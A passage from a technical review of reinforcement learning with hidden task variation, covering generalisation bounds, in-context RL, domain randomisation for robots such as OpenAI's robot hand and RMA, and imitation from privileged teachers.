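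Tamar and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, each task has its own binary number of T digits, and the states that the agent passes through spell out this number with high probability. Only the last action matters, and the right choice depends on the task. If all numbers are equally likely, an agent trained on 2ᵀ randomly drawn tasks will still not have seen about 37% of them. It can read a new number but doesn't know which action goes with it, so identifying the task doesn't help.

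An agent that can repeat the episode in the same task does much better. It guesses in the first episode, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. With k episodes, it therefore loses at most about 1/k of the return, whatever tasks it trained on. A policy that explores can therefore need far fewer training tasks than one that has to recognise the task. However, Tamar and colleagues leave open how to bias training toward such policies.

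Adding a penalty with weight λ to the objective gives better bounds. The penalty is smaller when the policy spreads its action probabilities more evenly, and it limits how much any one training task can change the policy. One of these bounds requires that, under any policy, no history be more than D times as likely in one task as in another. No finite D satisfies this in mazes with solid walls, because walking through a gap in one maze may be impossible in another. Adding a little noise to every transition makes D finite, but D may still grow exponentially with T.

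The other bound assumes a finite number of possible tasks, each with probability at least P_min, and has no exponential dependence on T. Apart from terms that vanish quickly, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2λT + √( C²T² / (2Nδ) + 24C³T³A / (δλN·P_min) )

where A is the number of actions. If λ shrinks as N^(−1/3), the bound does too, so halving it takes eight times as many training tasks.

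This result describes a rate of convergence more than it offers practical guidance. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tasks, 5 actions, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a 10% chance that the bound fails. Even with the best choice of λ, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 160 million draws, but the agent would have seen all 1,000 tasks after about 7,500 draws on average. Tamar and colleagues also note that real training finds only approximate solutions, which may generalise better than the exact optimum.

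### In-context reinforcement learning

Recent work often replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer can take the whole history as its input, or context, instead of compressing it into a hidden state. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when the transformer uses this history to adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer with reinforcement learning over multiple episodes, and report that it learned to solve environments it had never encountered.

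*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) measures adaptation from one attempt to the next. In a task that requires finding a key and then a door, agents with several kinds of memory reached the door in about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts, because they reused the layout they had found. An agent without long-term memory stayed near its first-attempt rate. Such improvement shows that an agent uses its memory, but a policy that recognises a training layout would improve too. Researchers therefore have to test on tasks that were absent from training to tell whether an agent is adapting or recognising a layout. *METTA* (2026) does this with Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On whole families of tasks held out of training, its memory-based method had success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher than other methods.

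A transformer can adapt well without working like a textbook Bayesian agent. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found that a transformer trained on navigation problems modelled on rodent experiments stored intermediate results alongside its memories and retrieved them when it had to act, which matched neither standard approach to reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a simpler problem, in which a transformer predicts returns but doesn't choose actions. After training on 20,000 tasks, the transformer's weights implemented temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating returns, and its errors on new tasks fell as the context grew.

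The clearest evidence on how many training tasks a model needs before it adapts to new tasks instead of recalling old ones comes from prediction problems. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 random processes. Throughout training, the transformers' predictions closely matched one of four Bayesian predictors, two that memorise the training processes and two that generalise to new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found, in several kinds of prediction problem, that greater task diversity makes transformers shift from memorising to generalising.

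More tasks usually mean more data, which could explain the change. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) rules this out in its setting by raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million training examples, which cut the examples per task from 50,000 to 6,250. The performance gap between training tasks and new tasks still narrowed, although for one of the two types of model, part of the narrowing came from worse performance on the training tasks.

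In the hidden-wall maze, adding more mazes would probably make recall harder mainly because the network has more solutions to store. Going from 128 mazes to 16,384 only doubles the minimum number of yes-or-no observations needed to identify one, from 7 to 14, but it multiplies the number of solutions by 128. A general search strategy needs the same amount of storage for any number of mazes.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples. With low task diversity, the transformers adapted only to functions from the training distribution, but with higher diversity they adapted to functions from the entire space. By analogy, a robot trained on a thousand floors with nearly the same friction might adapt to similar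 floors but fall on ice.

The thresholds from these prediction problems may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to collect its own evidence instead of being given examples. More diversity is not always better in reinforcement learning either. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on ten task distributions in turn. With intermediate diversity, the agents kept improving from one distribution to the next. With much higher diversity, this improvement stalled, although the agents did better when they returned to the first distribution. Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did not remove the stall.

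## Domain randomisation and the use of memory

Domain randomisation applies this kind of training to robots. The training tasks are different settings of one simulator, and the test is a single physical machine. A developer typically works in four steps:

1. Build a simulator that roughly matches the robot, and list the parameters that may be wrong, such as masses, friction and sensor noise.
2. Choose a range of values, or another probability distribution, for each parameter.
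3. Draw new values at the start of every training episode, and train one policy to maximise its average return over the draws.
4. Run the policy on the real robot without further training.

If the policy does not receive the parameter values, it faces a latent MDP, so the best policy may need memory, depending on what the developer randomises.

### Randomised appearance

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised only the visual input. Their networks estimated the position of an object on a table from a single image, and did not control a robot themselves. All the training images came from a crude renderer, with random textures, lights and camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. On 480 webcam photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images.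 A robot arm using these estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy depended on varied training images. It fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, and leaving irrelevant objects out of the images raised the average error on cluttered photographs from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, a 2021 paper, explains why domain randomisation works. It writes an image as o(x, e), where x is the relevant information, such as an object's position, and e is the irrelevant information, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over random draws of both. If the correct answer does not depend on e, as with the background colour of a video game, the network can learn to ignore e.

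Domain randomisation improves accuracy in reality but slightly reduces it in the simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate the orientation of a cube from camera images. Randomisation raised the network's error in simulation from 4.0° to 6.5° but lowered its error in reality from 128.8° to 7.8°.

### Robust and adaptive policies

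When the dynamics are randomised, the right action depends on the hidden parameters. For example, a robot might push blocks whose friction it cannot observe. Each block's ideal force m is drawn uniformly from a range of width w, and a push with force f loses (f − m)² of reward.

A robust policy makes the same choice for all blocks, and its best choice is the middle of the range, which loses w²/12 on average with every push. An adaptive policy identifies the variant while it acts. If the first push reveals m, the policy loses w²/12 on that push and nothing afterwards, so over ten pushes it loses a tenth as much as the robust policy. Doubling the width of the range quadruples the loss per push, but the adaptive policy still has this loss only on the first push.

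(Roboticists often call a policy robust simply because it tolerates variation. It need not maximise the worst-case return, as in the robust objective for fixed datasets.)

Real memoryless policies do better than this example suggests, because they can correct mistakes. A robot that sees that a block has stopped short can push it again, but it can't use the first error to choose a better force for the second push.

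### Pushing a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, compared the two kinds of policy on a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters and made little effort to calibrate the simulator. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. Most parameters stayed fixed within each episode of about four seconds.

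| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The benefit of memory is less certain. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless one in 8 of 12, but if the two were equally reliable, the recurrent policy would still lead by at least this much about one time in ten by chance.

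The recurrent policy may have used its memory to average out sensor noise as well as to identify the variant. When Peng and colleagues retrained it with some parameters held fixed, success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The noise changes at every step, so the policy cannot identify it once and then exploit it, but averaging several noisy readings can still help, and would do so even if every episode had the same physics.

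In another test, the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. They did not report the same test for a memoryless policy, so the success could come from either adaptation or robustness.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on a target or reached 50 targets in a row. In ten trials on the physical hand, the recurrent policy reached a median of 13 targets, while two memoryless policies reached medians of 3.5 and 3.

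In a simulator without randomisation, the recurrent and memoryless policies learned equally fast and performed equally well. Memory helped only when the simulator varied, although the variation included noise as well as physics. The recurrent network's hidden state provided more direct evidence. After five seconds of simulated handling, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from it correctly in 80% of cases, even though the size varied by at most 5% in either direction.

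The comparison on the physical hand is seriously weakened because the researchers tested the three policies at different times, and repairs often changed the robot between tests. When Akkaya and colleagues later ran the same recurrent policy on a modified version of the hand, its median fell from 13 to 2. Hardware changes can therefore matter as much as memory did in the original comparison.

The evidence for randomisation itself is stronger, because Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated between policies in those trials. The median was 13 with all randomisations, 2 without random physics and 0 with none.

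Akkaya and colleagues then trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using a method that sets the ranges automatically. Every range starts as a single value taken from measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the end of its range and measures the policy's performance. It widens the range if average performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if below a lower one. The researchers expected that, with enough variety, the network would have to learn to adapt instead of memorising a solution for each environment.

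They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube repeatedly. The first flip took longest, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. The average covered only trials with 50 successful flips, because trials in harder environments would otherwise have dropped out early and made the policy appear to improve.

Part of the speed-up occurs because the cube starts in a random position and becomes easier to handle once the hand has a good grip, rather than because of learning. To test the effect of memory separately, the researchers erased the network's hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips, without changing the cube or the physics. The flip after each reset took much longer, and the times then fell again. Since only the memory had changed, the policy must have been using information from earlier in the trial.

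Resampling the physics parameters in the middle of a trial also slowed the policy, and caused more failures than erasing its memory did. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When they disabled a random finger joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined. But the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start, perhaps because its memory had become less flexible.

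These experiments took place in simulation. For the physical hand, the researchers report only an impression that it was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors, their best policy completed at least half of a full scramble six times and the whole scramble twice. A full scramble is as difficult as solving the cube. When cameras alone tracked the cube's faces, the hand completed half of the scramble in two trials and never finished it.

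### Memory in other robots

*Isaac Gym* (2021), which introduced a faster simulator, reproduced the block task and also found that recurrent networks performed better than memoryless ones, though it compared them only in simulation.

Research on walking robots has had mixed results. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) trained ten recurrent and ten memoryless networks with randomised dynamics, and ten of each without. Without randomisation, the recurrent networks earned much more reward in training than the memoryless ones but transferred no better, apparently because they had overfitted to the simulator. Randomisation improved both kinds, and the recurrent networks trained with it performed best.

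In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), however, a memoryless policy trained with randomisation performed best in every test on a real humanoid. A policy given a short history did about as well when stepping in place. The researchers did not test their recurrent policy on the robot because they thought it might be too slow to choose actions in real time. Walking may sometimes resemble the cartpole problem, in which one response suits many variants.

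### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomisation remains a standard tool. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls it widely adopted and still divides it into visual and dynamics randomisation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, credits it with reducing every kind of mismatch between simulation and reality. The review describes domain adaptation, which uses real data to align the two, as reducing only differences in perception. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives domain adaptation a larger role and includes methods that align the simulator's physics with the robot's.

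Researchers now apply randomisation to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varies the background, irrelevant objects, camera position, lighting and table height. Most of these changes affect only the picture. Table height also changes the movement the robot has to make, but a camera can show the height.

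The 2026 study also compares drawing new values once per episode with drawing them at every step. Either choice makes sense for lighting, which the robot should ignore anyway. But redrawing friction at every step would make memory useless, because the robot could no longer use earlier steps to infer the current friction. Redrawing the labelling rule in the guessing game would have the same effect.

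### How far the policy can fall short of the optimum

Chen and colleagues analyse theoretically how much return domain randomisation loses. They model the simulator as a latent MDP with M equally likely settings, one of which is the real world, and assume that training finds the optimal history-dependent policy for this latent MDP. Each episode lasts H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. They define the gap as the best attainable return in the real world minus the trained policy's return there. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average in every setting.

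| Simulator settings | Growth of the gap with H |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, any two distinguishable | At most log³ H |
| Finitely many, some possibly almost identical | At most √H, apart from logarithms |
| Infinitely many, with similar returns near the real world | At most √H, apart from logarithms |
| Some states unreachable from others | Can be proportional to H |

Lengthening an episode from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies log³ H by 8, √H by about 32 and H by 1,000. In the first three cases, the average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

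Memory makes this possible. In the earlier example of the dry or icy floor, a robot that tests the floor with one fast step and remembers the result loses nothing if the floor is dry and 5.2 if it is icy, however long the episode. A robot that always walks slowly loses 0.8 per step on a dry floor, so its gap grows in proportion to the episode length H.

Nobody knows what the trained policy does, so Chen and colleagues' proof compares it with a policy they design themselves. Suppose the designed policy loses at most C in every setting. The trained policy is optimal, meaning it has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M settings add up to at most MC. None of these losses can be negative, so no single one, including the loss in the real world, can exceed MC.

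It remains to design a policy with a small C. If any two settings are distinguishable, the designed policy goes to the states where they differ, tries the revealing actions repeatedly and rules out settings that fit the results poorly. It then acts optimally for the one that is left. A mistake at this stage could reduce the return on every remaining step, so the probability of a mistake has to shrink roughly as 1/H. The number of trials needed for this grows only logarithmically with H. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

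D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states and δ measures how much any two settings differ at their most revealing state and action. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten the analysis so that the gap grows with log H instead of log³ H.

If two settings are almost identical, the agent may never find out which is real. For this case, Chen and colleagues use the fact that the agent can always get back to any state, which lets them treat an episode as the first H steps of an endless task. This changes the best attainable return by at most D. They then use a learning algorithm designed for endless tasks, whose total loss grows as √H, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(DMH) for every such set of simulators.

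The assumption about reachable states rules out irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, with a reward of 1 per step behind one and nothing behind the other. If the rewarding door differs between simulator settings and the agent can't tell in advance which door it is, every policy loses at least H/2 in one of the settings. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural for robots because an arm can usually return to an earlier position, but OpenAI's robot hand could not pick up a block it had dropped.

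The bounds are also not very informative for short episodes. With 100 settings and D = 40, ignoring constants and logarithms, the √H upper bound falls below the largest possible loss only after D²M³ = 1.6 billion steps. The Rubik's cube hand, at 12.5 actions per second, would take about four years to reach that point. The lower bound falls below the largest possible loss after 4,000 steps, or about five minutes, so the theory allows a wide range of losses.

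In the OpenAI experiments, no setting of the simulator matched the real world exactly. The simulator for the block task treated soft contacts as rigid and turned the hand's joints directly, whereas the real hand uses tendons. No choice of friction or mass removes these differences. The theory can explain why a policy with memory can cope with unknown parameters, but not why it copes with errors that no parameter represents.

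### Choosing the ranges

A randomisation range that is too narrow may leave out the real robot, but widening it makes training harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the block task without randomisation and about 100 years to reach the same performance with it. Akkaya and colleagues found that wider fixed ranges took longer to learn from scratch, and suspected that beyond some width the policy would never learn. Their automatic method was faster because it started with an easy problem.

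Widening the ranges also weakens the guarantee when there are infinitely many settings. If p is the probability that a randomly drawn setting is close to the real world, the bound is proportional to 1/p, plus a small term for the remaining difference. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges can divide p by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By this reasoning, a developer should choose the narrowest ranges that still include the real world's values.

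The robot hand did better with wider ranges. In the block task, the policy with hand-chosen ranges reached a median of 1 target on the physical robot, while one with automatic ranges reached 11.5 after the same training time. A policy with still wider ranges reached 42, although it also trained for longer and at a larger scale. By the end of training, the automatic method was drawing gravity from between 6 and 14 m/s². The developers knew the strength of gravity, so this range cannot represent their beliefs about its real value. The range may have compensated for other errors in the simulator, or its variety may have forced the policy to adapt, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

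Developers can also fit the ranges to recorded data from the real robot, a method called offline domain randomisation. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that chooses the distribution p over parameters ξ that makes the recorded transitions most likely, by maximising

Σ log E_ξ∼p [ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

where the sum runs over the recordings. They prove that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real robot and that the data distinguish the true parameters from all others.

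This concentration could greatly improve Chen and colleagues' guarantee. For a finite set of settings, the comparison argument bounds the gap by C/p, where p is now the probability of drawing the real setting. With 100 equally likely settings, the bound is 100C. If the fitted distribution gives the real setting a probability of at least one half, the bound is at most 2C. Some practical support comes from DROPO, a 2023 method of this kind, which Fickinger and colleagues cite as having transferred better than uniform ranges on standard benchmarks.

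With little data, however, the fit can be overconfident. For a single recorded transition, the formula is highest when all the probability is on the parameter value that makes that transition most likely, whereas a Bayesian posterior would also keep other values that fit reasonably well. More data of the same kind may not help. If the arm never touched the puck in the recordings, every value of the puck's friction explains them equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data best, so it could settle on a narrow range around the wrong friction. Training would then not reward the policy for learning to recognise the right one.

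## Giving the variant to the policy or to its teacher

A simulator stores the friction of every floor it generates, so a developer can add that number to the policy's input. With that input, the family of floors is an ordinary MDP if only friction varies. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Contextualize Me* why a memoryless policy may need it. One policy can be optimal in two variants unless they share a state in which the best actions differ. In that case, a policy that sees only the state must act wrongly in at least one of the variants.

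### Visible context in CARL

This argument does not establish how much a trained agent gains from seeing the context. To measure that, *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a library of familiar environments with adjustable features such as gravity and friction.

They first estimated how much performance an agent loses when it trains on many variants without seeing the context. In cartpole, they trained a general agent on 64 pole lengths and a specialised agent on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished about 40% fewer episodes. This gap may not come from missing information. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris had found that the same response suits every pole in their version of cartpole, and learning to balance 64 poles may be harder than learning to balance one.

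Comparing general agents with and without the context isolates the effect of seeing it, and that effect varied by task. On a simulated walker task with varying viscosity, agents that saw the context learned faster and failed less often in tests. On a pendulum task with varying length, seeing the context made no meaningful difference to the average score. Some pendulum agents failed to learn at all when their input included every context feature, including features that never changed.

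In a Super Mario game, Benjamins and colleagues gave one agent the random numbers used to generate each level. It did no better than an agent without them on 16 training levels but did better on 16 new ones. The agent may have used the numbers to infer off-screen parts of the level, or they may have represented the visible parts in a form that was easier to use.

Whether or not they saw the context, agents did not generalise reliably to new combinations of familiar values or to values outside their training range. When pole length and the interval between control updates both varied, agents that saw the context handled more of the long intervals. When pole length and gravity varied together, agents without the context did much better, perhaps because the two effects partly cancel. A policy that has only received friction values between 0.5 and 1 has had no chance to learn what a value of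 2 means, so it may be as unable to use that number as it would be to use an unfamiliar map.

### Estimating the context from recent experience

A real robot rarely has a sensor for the friction ahead of it. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains two networks in simulation. The first, a universal policy, receives the current state and the true physical parameters. The second, an online system identification network, receives the last few states and actions and predicts those parameters. At test time, the policy uses the predictions in place of the true values.

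The combination initially performed poorly because the identification network had trained only on runs in which the policy received the correct parameters. At test time, a wrong prediction led to an unsuitable action, which produced motion unlike the training data and so caused further errors. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on the network's own predictions, labeling those runs with the true parameters, adding them to the training data, and retraining the network. After three to five rounds, the system performed almost as well as a policy given the true parameters.

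Yu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, including throwing a block of unknown mass and hopping on a floor of unknown friction. In one test, the pole lengths and masses lay outside the training range, and the system did better with its own estimates than with the true values. The researchers suggest that the network switches between behaviours the policy has already learned. An estimate within the training range may also be more useful to the policy than a correct value outside it.

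Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed a related method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for a four-legged robot. Training has two phases:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an encoder and a base policy together. The encoder compresses 17 numbers, which describe friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height, into a vector z of eight numbers. The base policy receives z, the robot's current state and its previous action, and sets target angles for the joints.
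2. Supervised learning trains an adaptation module to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. As in Yu and colleagues' method, the policy acts on the module's own predictions while the module learns.

On the robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates z 10 times a second, while the base policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared the following policies in simulation, over three training runs and 1,000 episodes per run:

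| Policy | Information about the variant | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True z | 76.2% |
| RMA | z estimated from the last half-second | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | None, in training or in the test | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimated physical parameters | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | None in the test | 52.1% |
| Trial runs in the test environment | z fitted to 40,000 steps of experience | 41.7% |

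The robust policy is the fairest baseline, because it learned to walk without z. Comparing against the policy with its adaptation module switched off exaggerates the benefit of adapting, since the base policy had learned to rely on z. System identification did worse than the robust policy, perhaps because it estimated details that the robot did not need. Different sets of parameters can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and z only has to capture the differences that change the best action.

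The simulator redrew the physical parameters about once a second on average, so the variant changed during an episode. This helps explain why the method that needed 40,000 steps came last. That method might do better on a floor that doesn't change.

With RMA, the real robot carried payloads of up to 12 kg, about its own weight. With the module switched off, it usually stayed upright but stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg. With the module on, it also crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two components of the estimated z changed when the robot slipped and did not return to their old values when its gait recovered. The module therefore seems to have detected that the surface was slippery, not just that the robot had stumbled.

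This method relies on ordinary walking to reveal the variant. In the earlier example of the dry or icy floor, the slow gait produces the same observations on both, so the module cannot distinguish them. A module trained to minimise squared error would predict a z halfway between dry and icy, which the base policy may never have received in training. Training also gave the base policy no incentive to test the floor, because it always received the true z.

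### A critic that sees the hidden state

Developers can also use the context during training without giving it to the policy. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks, the policy (the actor) and a critic that estimates the policy's expected return. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic predicted. The robot uses only the actor after training, so the critic can receive the true friction. It then predicts a low return on ice from the start, so a fall there reduces the probability of the preceding action by less.

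*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls this method asymmetric actor-critic and credits it to a 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues. The critic evaluates the policy's actions but does not specify which actions to take, so the policy still has to find good ones by trial and error.

### The imitation gap

A privileged teacher gives the policy more direct guidance. The developer first trains a teacher with access to the hidden state, which makes the teacher's task an ordinary MDP, and then trains a student without that access to copy the teacher's actions. Song and colleagues call the second step distillation and note successes in driving, robotics and language models.

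But a student can copy such a teacher perfectly and still perform badly. Suppose there are two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1, and they change places at random between episodes. A sign shows which is which, but reading it gives a reward of −0.1. A teacher that is given the doors' positions never reads the sign and always gets a return of 1. The student sees the teacher open the left door in half the episodes and the right door in the other half, and nothing in the student's observations predicts which. It learns to pick a door at random, which has an expected return of 0. The best policy for an agent without the teacher's information is to read the sign and then open the correct door, for a return of 0.9.

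Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained to match the teacher's action probabilities learns an average of the teacher's policies. Let h be the student's history, c the context, and b(c | h) the probability of each context given that history in the training data. Then

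π_student(a | h) = Σ b(c | h) · π_teacher(a | c, h)

where the sum runs over contexts. The student cannot tell the contexts apart after history h, so it has to use the same action probabilities in all of them, and the average fits the teacher's actions best. If the teacher never takes an action in any of these contexts, every term for that action is zero, so the student never takes it either.

More demonstrations would not teach the student to read the sign. DAgger, an algorithm in which the teacher supplies the correct action for situations the student reaches by itself, would not either. Once the student had read the sign, the teacher could supply the correct door to open, but it would never supply reading the sign as the correct action.

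Averaging does less harm when the teacher's own actions reveal the context. On the dry or icy floor, an informed teacher uses the fast gait if the floor is dry and the slow gait if it is icy, so a student that doesn't yet know the floor picks each gait with equal probability. It takes about one slow step on average before its first fast step, which reveals the floor. If DAgger has taught it what to do next, it earns about 9.0 over 20 steps, compared with 9.4 for the best policy. The student tests the floor only by accident, so it would also do so in a six-step episode, where testing isn't worthwhile.

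The gap can also arise when there is nothing to learn about the context. In Weihs and colleagues' Poisoned Doors problem, one door gives a reward of 1 but requires a long code that is the same in every episode. Another door, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give a penalty of 2. An informed teacher goes straight to the door worth 2. With four doors, a student that copies it loses 0.67 on average, although it could earn 1 by using the code. No mixture of the informed policies includes the safe action of entering the code. Similarly, no such mixture includes staying in Ghosh and colleagues' example, where staying is the best memoryless policy.

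A student that learns from reward does not have this limitation, because it can discover by trial and error that the sign or the code is useful. A privileged critic can help, but it needs the student's history as well as the hidden state. Reading the sign raises the return that a competent student can expect, but it doesn't change which door is correct, so a critic that received only the identity of the correct door would give the same estimate before and after. Song and colleagues describe methods like asymmetric actor-critic as necessary where the policy must gather information, but more resource-intensive than distillation.

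### Copying the teacher only where possible

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. An auxiliary network sees what the student sees and learns only to imitate the teacher. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and this network's. The training loss for the student is

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−αd)

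where α controls how quickly the weight w falls as the two policies diverge. At the two doors, the teacher chooses the correct door with certainty and the auxiliary network gives it a probability of one half, so d = ln 2 and w = 2^(−α). If α is 5, imitation has a weight of only 3%, and the student learns mainly from reward. Once the student has read the sign, the auxiliary network can predict the teacher's choice exactly, so w rises to 1 and the student copies the teacher.

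Weihs and colleagues report an average reward of 1 for ADVISOR in Poisoned Doors, compared with −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for pure reinforcement learning. ADVISOR's student probably uses reward to learn which door to choose and the teacher to learn how to enter the code.

They designed this problem to show the imitation gap, so it is a favourable test. In simulated homes, where an agent had to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. Where the agent had to find a type of object, ADVISOR ended training slightly behind reinforcement learning, with 29.9% success compared with 31.6%. But it learned faster. After a tenth of the training, it had reached 22.7% and reinforcement learning 11.1%.

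The weight reflects only disagreement about the current action. Suppose the sign is in a corridor that the teacher always walks straight through on its way to the doors. The auxiliary network can predict every step in the corridor, so ADVISOR gives imitation full weight there and trains the student to walk past the sign. The student would have to learn to go back to the sign after reaching the doors.

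### When a privileged teacher is good enough

Distillation can work well if the student is rarely in much doubt about the hidden state. Song and colleagues measure this doubt at each step by the decodability error, the average of

1 − (probability of the most likely hidden state given the history)

For the two doors, this error is 0.5 until the student reads the sign. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that a student who copies the teacher by averaging over the correct belief loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the episode, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the student is 99.9% sure on average at each of 100 steps, it loses at most 0.2. The bound can be far above the actual loss, since uncertainty does no harm if the teacher would act the same way in every likely state. The paper also finds that distillation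 may fail when the teacher's actions differ greatly between states.

Song and colleagues analyse a model in which an observation normally identifies the hidden state but is occasionally misleading. If the dynamics are deterministic, the student can use the history to correct for a misleading observation, and distillation is competitive with reinforcement learning. If the state changes at random, the student cannot infer the latest change from the history, so some error may remain however much it trains. In experiments with simulated walking robots that learned from camera images, distillation became less competitive as the researchers added more motor noise.

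A variant that stays fixed adds no new uncertainty during an episode, so distillation should work well if ordinary behaviour reveals the variant. RMA, which distils the vector z instead of the teacher's actions, came within three percentage points of its informed expert, even though the variant sometimes changed mid-episode.

The teacher that performs best does not always produce the best student. Song and colleagues found that training the teacher with extra motor noise could produce a better student, even when the student's environment didn't have that noise. They attribute this to the teacher's smoother behaviour. If the teacher acts similarly in similar states, a student that confuses two of those states makes a smaller mistake.

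### Demonstrators with less information

The imitation gap would disappear in the two-door problem if the teacher didn't know the answer either. The teacher would then have to read the sign, and the student could copy that. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to human demonstrators in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. They hide part of the task from the demonstrator but record the full observation. A recurrent network then learns to copy the demonstrator's actions from the full observation.

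In Procgen's maze game, ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze and took an average of 29 steps to reach the goal. Blindfolded demonstrators saw only the area around the character, so they had to search and took an average of 52 steps. Students of both groups did well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, students of the blindfolded group kept improving as they trained, while the scores of the other students declined slightly. The same happened in heist, a maze game with keys and locks.

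Longer demonstrations also provide more training data, so a further test with 100 mazes compared 2,000 blindfolded demonstrations with 4,600 ordinary ones, so that both sets had about the same number of steps. The student trained on the ordinary ones still generalised poorly.

In these games the student sees everything that the ordinary demonstrator sees. The demonstrator's advantage is that it can read any new maze, which a student trained on 200 mazes cannot do reliably. A student that misreads the maze can still succeed by copying a search, but not by copying the shortest route. The robot zookeeper has the same reason to look through windows in a new zoo.

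The researchers also had people remotely control a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. In one experiment, the robot learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, and was then tested on those shapes and two new ones:

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
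| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
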